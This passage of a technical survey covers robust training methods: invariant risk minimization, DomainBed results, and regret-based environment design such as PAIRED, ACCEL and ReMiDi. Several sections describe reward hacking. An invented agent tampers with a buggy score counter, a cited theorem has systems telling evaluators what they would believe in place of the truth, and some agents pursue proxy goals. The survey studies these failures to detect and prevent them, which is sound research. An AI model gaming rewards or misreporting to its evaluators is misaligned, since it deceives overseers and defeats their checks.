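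Later analyses found that IRM can fail at its aim. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, under mild conditions, a predictor that uses only the unstable features can satisfy IRM's requirements and have a lower training loss than the best stable predictor, so training would select the unstable one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple family of environments with two binary features in which the practical version of IRM selects a worse predictor than ordinary training. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) report that penalty-based approximations of IRM often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training. They attribute this to the penalty and propose a new one.

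### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

Invariant risk minimization belongs to the field of *domain generalization*, in which researchers train a network on several environments and test it on one it has never seen. By 2020 the field had dozens of methods, but researchers had tested them on different datasets with different tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks on it. They compared nine methods on seven image datasets, hiding one environment at a time during training.

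No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The first two columns of the table give accuracy with settings chosen using held-out images from the training environments, and the last column gives accuracy with settings chosen using images from the test environment. Each Colored MNIST figure averages three tests, one per hidden environment, so it is higher than accuracy in the reversed environment alone.

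| Method | Average over seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL, which matches feature statistics across environments | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST appears only in the last column. Models that follow the colour score better on held-out training images, so a developer who tunes on those images will choose settings that weaken the penalty. To see that IRM works, the developer needs images in which colour is misleading, but it might then be simpler to train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

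They attribute ordinary training's strength partly to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the images). They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, much like the random textures in domain randomization.

The test environments may also have been too easy. The TCRI paper suggests that in standard benchmarks the hidden environment often resembles a mixture of the training ones, which averaging handles well. For a harder test, the paper rearranged PACS, a dataset of photographs, cartoons and paintings. In one environment, guitars, houses and other "urban" subjects were cartoons and animals such as giraffes were paintings. In another, the styles were swapped. When each of these two environments was hidden in turn, ordinary training scored 31.2% and 42.8% on the two-way choice between urban subjects and animals, and group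 DRO scored 37.7% and 42.1%.

The paper's method scored 62.8% and 62.3%, but it may not have learned to recognize the subjects. In the first test, IRM also scored exactly 62.8% when the researchers chose its settings using test images, so both networks may have been giving the more common label every time. On Colored MNIST, the method's worst accuracy was 53.0%, far better than the others' 10% but barely better than guessing. A network can raise its minimum accuracy by discarding information, because even random guessing has the same expected accuracy in every environment.

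The comparison has changed less since 2020 than one would expect from the number of new methods. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) reports that existing methods still often fail to beat ordinary training consistently, and attributes this to theories that assume many varied environments. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ordinary training a persistent puzzle and argues for telling the network which environment it is in so that it can adapt its predictions.

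For the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tested eight specialized methods, none of them IRM or group DRO, and judged most of the gains over ordinary training marginal. The best method for recognizing sentiment scored 66.6%, against 65.6% for ordinary training. The best method for diagnosing motor faults scored 78.2%, against 69.9% for ordinary training, but networks trained on the target environment reached 99.9%. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, so a developer couldn't have picked the right method from results on another task.

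Larger gains have come from pretraining, in which a network learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images before training on the task. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested such a network on five DomainBed datasets. The best method, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, scored 78.1%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary training and 65.0% for CORAL. It scored 84.7% on images that pretraining had already matched well with their labels and 57.1% on the others. The pretraining data may also have included images similar to those in the "unseen" environments. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that attributes much of the success of large pretrained models on these tests to such images.

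These results fit the reweighting argument. Pretraining adds data that includes many more situations in which a misleading feature fails, while IRM, CORAL and group DRO can use only the contrasts already present in the training environments.

### Several incidental features at once

Li and colleagues (2022) found that methods that reduced a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another, which they called a "Whac-A-Mole" problem.

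An invented example shows how group DRO could do this. Suppose a network has to distinguish city cars from country cars. The background matches the label in 95% of photographs, and so does an object standing next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The car's own appearance identifies it 90% of the time. The developers know about the background but not the object, so they form four groups from the label and the background:

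| Rule | Accuracy where the background matches | Accuracy where it doesn't | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the object | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Look at the car | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Selecting features by worst-group score correctly rules out the background, but then picks the object. The object predicts the label equally well in all four groups, so relying on it scores as well as relying on a real property of the car. This outcome is more likely because, as Delzer and Bender describe, when several features predict the label, networks tend to rely on the simplest, such as a watermark or a colour cast, and the next simplest may be another shortcut.

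Splitting the groups by object as well would fix this case, but each two-valued feature doubles the number of groups. Ten such features and two labels give 2,048 groups, many of which would be nearly empty. If the background and the object each mismatch the label in 5% of photographs, independently, both mismatch in only 0.25%, or 12 photographs in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. With a third such feature, all three would mismatch in less than one photograph on average.

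Some features don't vary across environments, so no grouping of the existing data can expose them. Delzer and Bender mention a network that detected pneumonia partly from markers on the X-rays that differed between hospitals. Testing the network at a new hospital could reveal this. But if every hospital fitted the sickest patients with a breathing tube before taking the X-ray, a network that relied on the tube would do well at all of them. It would fail on patients who hadn't been diagnosed yet, for whom a detector is most useful.

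### A mouse that rewrites its score

The flaw can also be in the reward. In the three invented mazes from the first section, the cheese is in the corner in E1 (97% of training), elsewhere in E2 (2%) and walled off in E3 (1%). Suppose the scoring program has a bug that makes it record a return of 1 immediately after a certain sequence of moves. A tampering mouse uses the bug in every maze and never looks for cheese.

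| Recorded return | E1 | E2 | E3 | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Tampering mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawless cheese-seeker | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.989 | 0 | 1 |
| Corner-seeker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow cheese-seeker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 | 1 |

The tampering mouse wins under all three rules, but by far more under the worst-case rules. Its average is only 0.011 above that of the flawless cheese-seeker, a difference that might be too small to affect training. On the lowest return and the highest regret, it leads by a full point because of E3. When the counter worked, no mouse could earn anything in E3, so every mouse had zero regret there. With the bug, a return of 1 is possible in E3, so every mouse that doesn't tamper appears to fail completely.

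Developers can use regret to detect the tampering if they calculate the best possible return independently of the counter. A shortest-path program would give a best return of 0 for E3, so a recorded return of 1 would mean a regret of −1, which is impossible if the counter works. Developers lose this check when they estimate the best return from the recorded scores of other trained policies, because those policies may have found the same bug.

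### When the reward is wrong only in rare environments

A bug in every maze is the extreme case. More often the reward will be wrong in only a few unusual environments, but searching for bad cases can make those environments a large part of training.

Suppose the counter fails in one maze in a thousand. In the faulty mazes the cheese is walled off, but bumping a particular wall records a return of 1. Learning to bump that wall would raise a competent mouse's average return by at most 0.001. But its regret in a faulty maze is 1, compared with perhaps 0.1 elsewhere, so an adversary that looks for the highest regret will choose the faulty mazes. If half of the training mazes are drawn at random and the adversary chooses the other half, the share of faulty mazes rises from 0.1% to about 50%.

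Once the mouse has learned to bump the wall, its recorded regret in those mazes falls to zero and the adversary switches to other mazes. The final scores then show no weakness, even though training has taught the mouse an exploit it might otherwise never have practised. The mouse may still seek cheese in other mazes if it can recognize the faulty ones, but if not, it may start bumping into similar walls elsewhere.

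The counter can also make the opposite error and never register anything in some maze. Every policy then records 0 there, so regret is zero and an adversary that seeks high regret does not choose that maze. An adversary that seeks the lowest return keeps choosing it, and the mouse learns nothing, just as when the cheese is walled off.

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about systems that answer questions and earn reward when an evaluator judges the answers correct. In one example, a system reports whether a piece of code works, and a human engineer evaluates the report. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, reporting what is true and reporting what the engineer would believe are both optimal in training. But if the engineer makes mistakes in training and the system can learn their pattern, only reporting what the engineer would believe is optimal.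 Any system capable enough to act optimally in every environment will then predict the engineer's judgement instead of giving its honest view.

The paper doesn't consider an adversary that chooses the training environments, but the theorem implies that one could discourage honesty. An honest system has high regret on code that fools the engineer, because it loses reward there that another policy could earn. If honesty was one of two optimal policies, an adversary could make it no longer optimal by adding such code to training.

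The same concentration gives developers a chance to catch the errors. A reviewer who sampled mazes at random would find one faulty maze in every thousand, but most of the adversary's first selections would be faulty. If the reviewer inspected those selections before the mouse trained on them, they could repair the counter or remove the mazes. The inspection has to come early because the adversary stops selecting the faulty mazes as soon as the mouse has learned the exploit.

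## Adversarial environment design: searching for the environments with the highest regret

Reviewers can inspect high-regret environments only after a search has found them. *Adversarial environment design* is a family of training methods built around that search, and is part of a wider family called "unsupervised environment design". Developers supply a simulator with adjustable parameters, such as the position of every wall in a maze, and the policy trains on the settings where the search finds high regret.

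Regret is always zero in impossible environments, so a search for high regret avoids them. Among the solvable environments that a policy fails, the search also favours the easy ones. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, an agent that reaches the goal after $M$ steps, out of at most $T$, receives a reward of $1 - 0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, the best policy receives 0.964 in a maze that takes 10 steps and 0.64 in one that takes 100. An agent that fails in both has more regret in the short maze, so the search should offer that one first. Once the agent can solve short mazes, its regret there falls and the search moves on to longer ones, which produces a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

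### PAIRED: a maze-builder and two agents

Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developers want to use, the *antagonist* is a second agent that shows what is achievable, and a builder designs the mazes. Each round has four steps:

1. The builder places the starting square and the goal on an empty grid, then adds up to 50 walls one at a time.
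2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The learning algorithm updates the builder to raise this estimate, and updates the two agents on their own rewards.

If $R^A_i$ and $R^P_i$ are the returns of the antagonist and the protagonist on attempt $i$ out of $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat G(e) = \max_i R^A_i(e) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R^P_i(e)$$

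When walls cut off the goal, both agents earn 0 and so does the builder.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on mazes that people had designed to be difficult. It solved a spiral labyrinth in 40% of trials and a branching maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimizing builder solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither. In a second experiment, an adversary twisted the joints of a simulated hopper. At full strength, a return-minimizing adversary reduced the hopper's return to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without a hand-set limit.

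The maze comparison was less favourable to PAIRED than it looked. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the comparison had limited domain randomization to 25 walls. When they allowed both methods 50 walls, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

The theory behind PAIRED concerns a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The builder and the antagonist are both trained to maximize regret, so the proof treats them as a single player whose gains are the protagonist's losses. In a finite game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy also minimizes the largest loss the opponent can inflict. Since the loss here is regret, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy at equilibrium. If returns also divide cleanly into successes and failures, as the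 theorem in the first section requires, the protagonist succeeds wherever success is possible.

This guarantee depends on three assumptions. One is that training reaches an equilibrium, but networks that learn against each other can cycle instead, and Jiang and colleagues stress that their own theorems don't show convergence either.

The builder and the antagonist also have to coordinate. Without coordination, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Suppose neither agent can open doors and the builder never makes a locked room. Neither agent gains by learning to open doors, and the builder gains nothing by adding a locked room because both agents would fail in it. The three can therefore stay in equilibrium even though a better policy exists.

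Finally, like any worst-case score, the guarantee covers only the environments in the set, which here means those that the simulator's parameters can produce.

### Keeping the worst environments in a buffer

Jiang and colleagues replaced the learned builder with random generation and a memory. Their method, *robust prioritized level replay*, works as follows in the maze experiments:

1. Half the time, the program generates a random maze and runs the policy in it without training. It estimates the policy's regret and stores the maze in a buffer of 4,000 if the estimate is high enough.
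2. The rest of the time, it picks a maze from the buffer, trains the policy there and updates the maze's score.

The probability of picking maze $i$ depends on its score and on how long ago the program last used it:

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}(i)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}(j)^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The maze with the highest score has rank 1, $C_i$ is the episode in which the program last used maze $i$, and $c$ is the current episode. Jiang and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\rho$ to 0.3, which gives the top-ranked maze about 60% of the draws until its rank changes. The method therefore stays close to training on the single worst case.

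An earlier version of prioritized level replay also trained on the random mazes. Jiang and colleagues proved that this weakens the guarantee. If a share $s$ of training uses the highest-regret environments and the rest is random, the policy's highest regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to

$$2\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min})\,(1 - s)$$

where $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and $s = 0.5$, the bound is 1, which is as large as regret can get and so guarantees nothing. With $s = 0.95$ it is 0.1. Training only on replayed mazes removes the excess, at the price of discarding half the data.

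The theory suggested that less data would give a more robust policy, and the experiments supported this. The table gives average returns on eight kinds of unfamiliar maze and on copies of 20 Formula 1 tracks that were too intricate for the training generator to produce. All methods in the maze column could place 25 walls.

| Method | Mazes | Racing tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Return-minimizing builder | 0.0 | – |
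| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| Prioritized level replay | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 0.6 | 534 |

On the racing tracks, PAIRED's builder came to favour simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist couldn't drive even on ordinary ones. Generating tracks at random and selectively replaying them worked better than using PAIRED's builder. How much replay helps depends on the generator, though. With 50 walls, random mazes were already complex enough that domain randomization and every replay method solved almost all the test mazes after longer training.

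PAIRED's weakness may be partly due to how its networks learn. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED performs comparably to replay methods after adding a bonus that keeps the networks' choices varied and training one agent to imitate the other.

### Editing environments instead of starting afresh

As environments get larger and the policy improves, random generation finds useful environments less often. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) addresses this with ACCEL, which also edits environments from the buffer. After training on a stored maze, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. It then runs the policy in the edited maze without training and keeps the maze if the estimated regret is high. The buffer starts with empty rooms, and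 the mazes become more complex through many small edits.

Because ACCEL also trains only on selected environments, it has the same guarantee at equilibrium. ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time in mazes 51 squares wide, far larger than any in training. Robust prioritized level replay succeeded 25% of the time, and every other method failed. The successful agents roughly followed the rule of keeping the wall on their left.

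Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker. On terrain that mixed several obstacles, walkers trained with ACCEL succeeded 65% of the time, and those trained with replay succeeded 21% of the time. On the most extreme terrain, the rates were 12% and 1%, so even ACCEL's policies were far from succeeding wherever success is possible. For the walker, starting with simple terrain mattered more than the editing.

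Editing helps only if similar environments have similar regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe mazes where this fails. Each maze contains a key and a locked door, but in most of them the agent can walk round the door. When the door blocks the only route, the agent must fetch the key, so moving one object by one square can turn an easy maze into one that needs a new skill.

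### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best return

All three algorithms have to estimate the best possible return in each environment. PAIRED uses the antagonist's return as its estimate, which is zero whenever both agents fail, even if the maze is solvable. Dennis and colleagues probably ran into this problem when they tried a builder that moved across the grid square by square. Its early mazes seem to have been mostly impossible, so neither agent learned and the builder got no signal to improve. The agents learned to solve mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the standard builder.

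The replay methods avoid a second agent by using the policy's own *value network*. This network learns to predict the return from a state $s$ onwards, a prediction written $\hat V(s)$. One estimator compares the predictions with the highest return so far in that environment, $R_{\max}$, and averages the gap over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

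Another, *positive value loss*, measures how much better an episode went than the network predicted:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\; 0\Big), \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma \hat V(s_{k+1}) - \hat V(s_k)$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the surprise at step $k$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count. The maximum discards disappointments.

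Environments can also be scored by *learnability* instead of estimated regret. An environment that the policy solves with probability $p$ has learnability $p(1-p)$. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains this as the chance of a success to learn from, $p$, multiplied by the room for improvement, $1-p$.

The table compares these scores for a reward of 1 at the goal, with no discounting. It assumes an accurate value network and uses only the network's prediction at the start.

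| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Highest return so far, minus prediction | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved occasionally | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, positive value loss also averages $p(1-p)$, because the agent succeeds with probability $p$, each success beats the prediction by $1-p$, and failures count as zero. Real value networks are less accurate. If the network predicts 0.6 for a maze that the agent always solves, positive value loss gives that maze 0.4, more than the 0.25 for a maze that the agent solves half the time. The search then returns to the first maze, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

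The second row is the more serious gap for exposing exploits. In the invented mazes from the first section, the corner-seeker never reaches the cheese in E2, so its learnability there is 0 even though its regret is 0.95. An estimator would flag that maze only if it had outside evidence that the cheese is reachable, such as a competent antagonist reaching it.

Mead and colleagues argue that difficult environments should produce disappointments, which positive value loss throws away. Their estimator, *maximised negative advantage*, uses them. For each step $j$ of an episode, let $Q_j$ be the reward so far plus the predicted return from there:

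$$Q_j = \sum_{k=0}^{j-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^j \hat V(s_j), \qquad \hat G^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le j \le n} Q_j - Q_n$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.5 at the start of a maze, 0.9 when the mouse is beside the cheese and 0.1 after it takes a wrong turn. Without discounting, the estimate after two steps is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The rationale is that, if nothing in the maze is random, another policy could repeat the mouse's moves up to the best point and do better from there. Positive value loss scores the same run zero, because the mouse did worse than predicted. The full estimator averages over different numbers of steps $n$ and different starting points in the episode.

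This reasoning fails if the network's estimates are too high, because a walled-off maze can then look promising. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. This removes the impossible mazes, but also every solvable maze in the table's second row.

### How well the estimates work

Rutherford and colleagues tested the older estimators on a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by laser range readings. They collected 2,500 environments, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The estimator based on the highest return so far did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that environments the robot had mastered often scored as high as useful ones. The researchers suspect that poor value predictions are the cause,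 since the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

Their alternative, *sampling for learnability*, periodically runs the policy in thousands of random environments and keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$. By default, it keeps 1,000 of 5,000 and draws half of each training batch from these and the other half at random.

"No Regrets: Investigating and Improving Regret Approximations for Curriculum Discovery" tested robustness by generating 10,000 solvable environments, running each policy ten times in every one, and picking out the small percentage where that policy did worst. It then reran the policy in those environments so that bad luck in the first ten attempts wouldn't count against it. With the wheeled robot, all methods had similar success rates over the whole set, but on the worst environments, sampling for learnability did better than domain randomization, prioritized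 level replay and ACCEL.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested a version that scored environments by $1-p$ and allowed only solvable ones. This score is close to true regret when success is all or nothing, and it matched sampling for learnability. Without the solvability check, the same score did badly because impossible environments filled the training set. The minimax regret objective therefore seems sound in this task, and the failures come from not knowing the best return. Where a program can check solvability with little compute, as in a maze, developers may not need the other estimators.

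Learnability applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and measuring $p$ takes many extra runs. Mead and colleagues designed their estimator to need far fewer runs, and report that it improved on the earlier regret estimates in every training method they tried.

### When the highest regret cannot go any lower

A search for the highest regret can keep choosing environments where the agent can't improve, even if every regret estimate is exact. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other, and the agent can't tell which maze it is in. It earns 1 for finding the goal and loses 1 for choosing the wrong arm. The best it can do is guess, which gives an average return of 0. A policy that always took the correct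 arm would earn 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both mazes, and training can't lower it.

Suppose the simulator also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9. Regret there can't exceed 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the two T-mazes. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes has a highest regret of 1, whether it solves every ordinary maze or gets lost in all of them. Either way, it satisfies the minimax regret objective, so training gives it no incentive to learn to solve the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

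Learnability has the same problem. An agent that guesses succeeds in each T-maze half the time, so each maze gets the maximum learnability score of 0.25 although there is nothing to learn. Sampling for learnability would still show the agent some ordinary mazes, because it draws half of the training environments at random. Mixing in random environments is a practical remedy for regret-based methods too, but Jiang and colleagues' bound shows that it loosens the guarantee.

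Beukman and colleagues' refinement keeps the guarantee and continues training in rounds:

1. An adversary and a policy play the usual regret game until they reach equilibrium.
2. The program freezes the policy's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the environments the adversary has been using.
3. A new adversary searches the remaining environments for the highest regret, and training changes the policy only in situations that are not frozen.
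4. The last two steps repeat until the adversaries have covered every environment.

In the first round of the example, the agent ends up guessing in the T-mazes. The second adversary has to offer ordinary mazes, and the agent learns to solve them. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round keeps the highest regret overall at its lowest achievable level and never raises the highest regret among the remaining environments. In experiments where some regret could not be removed, their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning after standard regret-based training had stalled, and did significantly better.

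The frozen behaviour forces the agent to make the same opening moves in a T-maze and in an ordinary maze that begins exactly like one, even if other moves would suit the ordinary maze better. The proof assumes that every round reaches equilibrium, which is the same unproven step as in PAIRED. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that running enough rounds to cover every environment is infeasible.

### Learners that stop learning

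In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) found what looks like stagnation in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In its most complex setting, prioritized level replay kept prioritizing tasks that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability. The researchers say this may have happened because the agent's network became worse at learning. They don't claim that the regret was impossible to reduce.

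During training, the network's weights grew, its internal features became more alike, and its value predictions no longer reflected which situations led to better outcomes. The last problem is especially harmful to prioritized level replay, because positive value loss depends on those predictions. A deteriorating value network can therefore worsen both the agent's learning and the selection of its next tasks.

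The researchers changed the agent in two ways but kept the same rule for choosing tasks. They capped the size of the agent's weights, and they had the value network predict probabilities over a range of possible returns instead of a single number. With the same amount of experience, these changes raised success rates for prioritized level replay, ACCEL and sampling for learnability. In the most complex setting, capping the weights accounted for most of the gain. The study doesn't prove that weight growth caused the decline, but it does show that an agent can stall even when the search can still find useful environments.

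### Larger environments and environments written as code

As the grid grows, random search becomes less likely to find the rare mazes that need a key. Mead and colleagues therefore returned to a learned builder, but made its task easier. It starts with a blank maze and fills in each part only when the agent is about to see it. It then earns reward for the squares it has just placed, according to the regret estimate for the agent's next few steps. A builder like PAIRED's gets a single reward for a whole maze, including parts the agent never visits. Combined with maximised negative advantage, the new builder matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did substantially better in large ones.

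Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, use knowledge that developers often already have about which environments are harder versions of others. Their method, PATH, arranges environments in a graph and moves the agent to a harder one only after it has done well enough on the current one. PATH follows random paths at first, because a high regret estimate doesn't distinguish one region from another when the agent is bad at nearly everything. It then concentrates on regions where positive value loss, its estimate of regret, is high. PATH outperformed prioritized level replay and ACCEL in grid mazes and on the two-legged walker.

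The methods so far adjust parameters that a developer has listed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) introduces DiCode, a system in which a language model writes new environments as Python programs. The environments are variants of Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat. DiCode selects an environment that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants are all still too hard. The language model receives the agent's results, describes a new variant and writes its code. The variant can change the map, the starting equipment or the rules of combat. After a test run to catch programming errors, it joins the training set. Replay then favours environments with high learnability, and a fifth of all training takes place in the original game.

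DiCode's agents earned a 17% higher average return than the best earlier method, and sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained by other methods never won. DiCode doesn't use regret to select environments, so the equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply. But its environments can vary in far more ways than a grid of walls can, and a language model could in principle vary a feature that no developer had thought to list.

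Agents also bypassed the curriculum by collecting the frequent small rewards Craftax gives for things like eating and gathering materials, instead of pursuing the new environment's goal. Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for reaching that goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game. Without the bonus, the language model couldn't distinguish an environment that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring. The same ambiguity affects any method that chooses environments by success rate, since an agent competently pursuing a different goal fails as often as an incompetent one.

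## Whether regret-based training changes the learned goal

Most experiments on adversarial environment design measure whether agents become more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether searching for high-regret environments also changes which goal an agent learns. The question matters because a method that improves an agent's skills without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse. The team proved one theorem about average return and one about highest regret, then trained simulated mice in three kinds of maze.

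### Mazes that hide the wrong goal and mazes that expose it

The theory sorts environments by whether training in them can discourage the proxy goal. In a *non-distinguishing* environment, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. In a *C-distinguishing* environment, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return on the intended goal at least $C$ below the maximum.

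The second definition includes the words "some policy" because several policies can be equally good under a proxy goal. If walls cut off the corner but not the cheese, a mouse that cares only about the corner can't reach its goal. Going to the cheese and ignoring it are then equally good under the proxy goal, so training in that maze penalizes only some of the policies that fit that goal.

Distinguishing environments make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The most dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. Developers must be able to train in distinguishing environments, and the reward there must be correct, but they don't need to know which environments these are or what the proxy goal is.

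### A good average leaves room for the wrong goal

With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, both theorems assume only that training gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score. The first theorem covers training on average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where it falls short of the best average return by at least $\beta C$.

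The proof constructs such a policy:

1. In every non-distinguishing environment, the policy does what is best for the proxy goal. By definition this is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing.
2. In every distinguishing environment, it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose at least $C$.
3. In training, it loses return only in the distinguishing environments, and at most 1 in each. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the margin.
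4. In deployment, it loses at least $C$ in a share $\beta$ of environments, so its average loss is at least $\beta C$.

Suppose 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, all deployment mazes are, and $C$ is 0.9. The theorem shows that some policy then comes within 0.01 of the best average in training but loses at least 0.9 in deployment. Whether training finds such a policy depends on inductive bias, which the theory leaves out.

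### Low regret everywhere rules it out

The second theorem covers training on highest regret. If a policy's highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every mixture of the same environments.

The proof is short. A policy that can observe which environment it is in can act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable highest regret is 0. The policy's own highest regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. Its regret in deployment is an average over environments, with shares $q(e)$, and an average can't exceed the maximum:

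$$\sum_e q(e)\,G(\pi; e) \;\le\; \max_e G(\pi; e) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The proxy goal doesn't appear in this argument, so the bound holds for every proxy goal, including those nobody has thought of. If the adversary can only find environments whose regret is within $\delta$ of the highest, the bound loosens to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse. A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every mixture has a maximum regret of at most $\varepsilon$, because one of those mixtures consists entirely of the environment where its regret is highest. Other training methods might find such a policy, but it would still be an approximate minimax regret policy.

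The two theorems use the same symbol for their margins, but the second margin is harder to reach. An average loss of 0.01 allows complete failure in 1% of mazes, while a maximum regret of 0.01 rules out complete failure in any maze. The second theorem therefore assumes most of what a developer would want, and the practical question is whether training can achieve it. The experiments used 13-by-13 grids, which allow more than $10^{50}$ arrangements of walls, too many for any program to check.

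### Three tasks for a mouse

In each task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed two maze generators, one for each kind of maze. The distinguishing kind made up between 0.001% and 10% of the mixture, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Task | Mostly non-distinguishing mazes | Mostly distinguishing mazes | Proxy goal | Distinguishing share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
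| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

In the second task, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first never gets the cheese. In the third, reward comes only from opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is therefore sensible when keys are scarce but wastes time when chests are.

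They compared domain randomization with robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, which both keep a buffer of high-regret mazes. They ran each regret-based method with two ways of calculating regret. For the realistic version, they assumed that the best possible return in a maze was the highest the mouse had earned there. For the exact version, they computed the best possible return with a path-finding program, which in the third task had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse's starting square but could not turn one kind of maze into the other.

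After training, each mouse ran in 256 new mazes from the distinguishing generator. Domain randomization failed below the shares in the table, but the regret-based methods mostly still worked at lower shares. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. Replay with estimated regret was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods.

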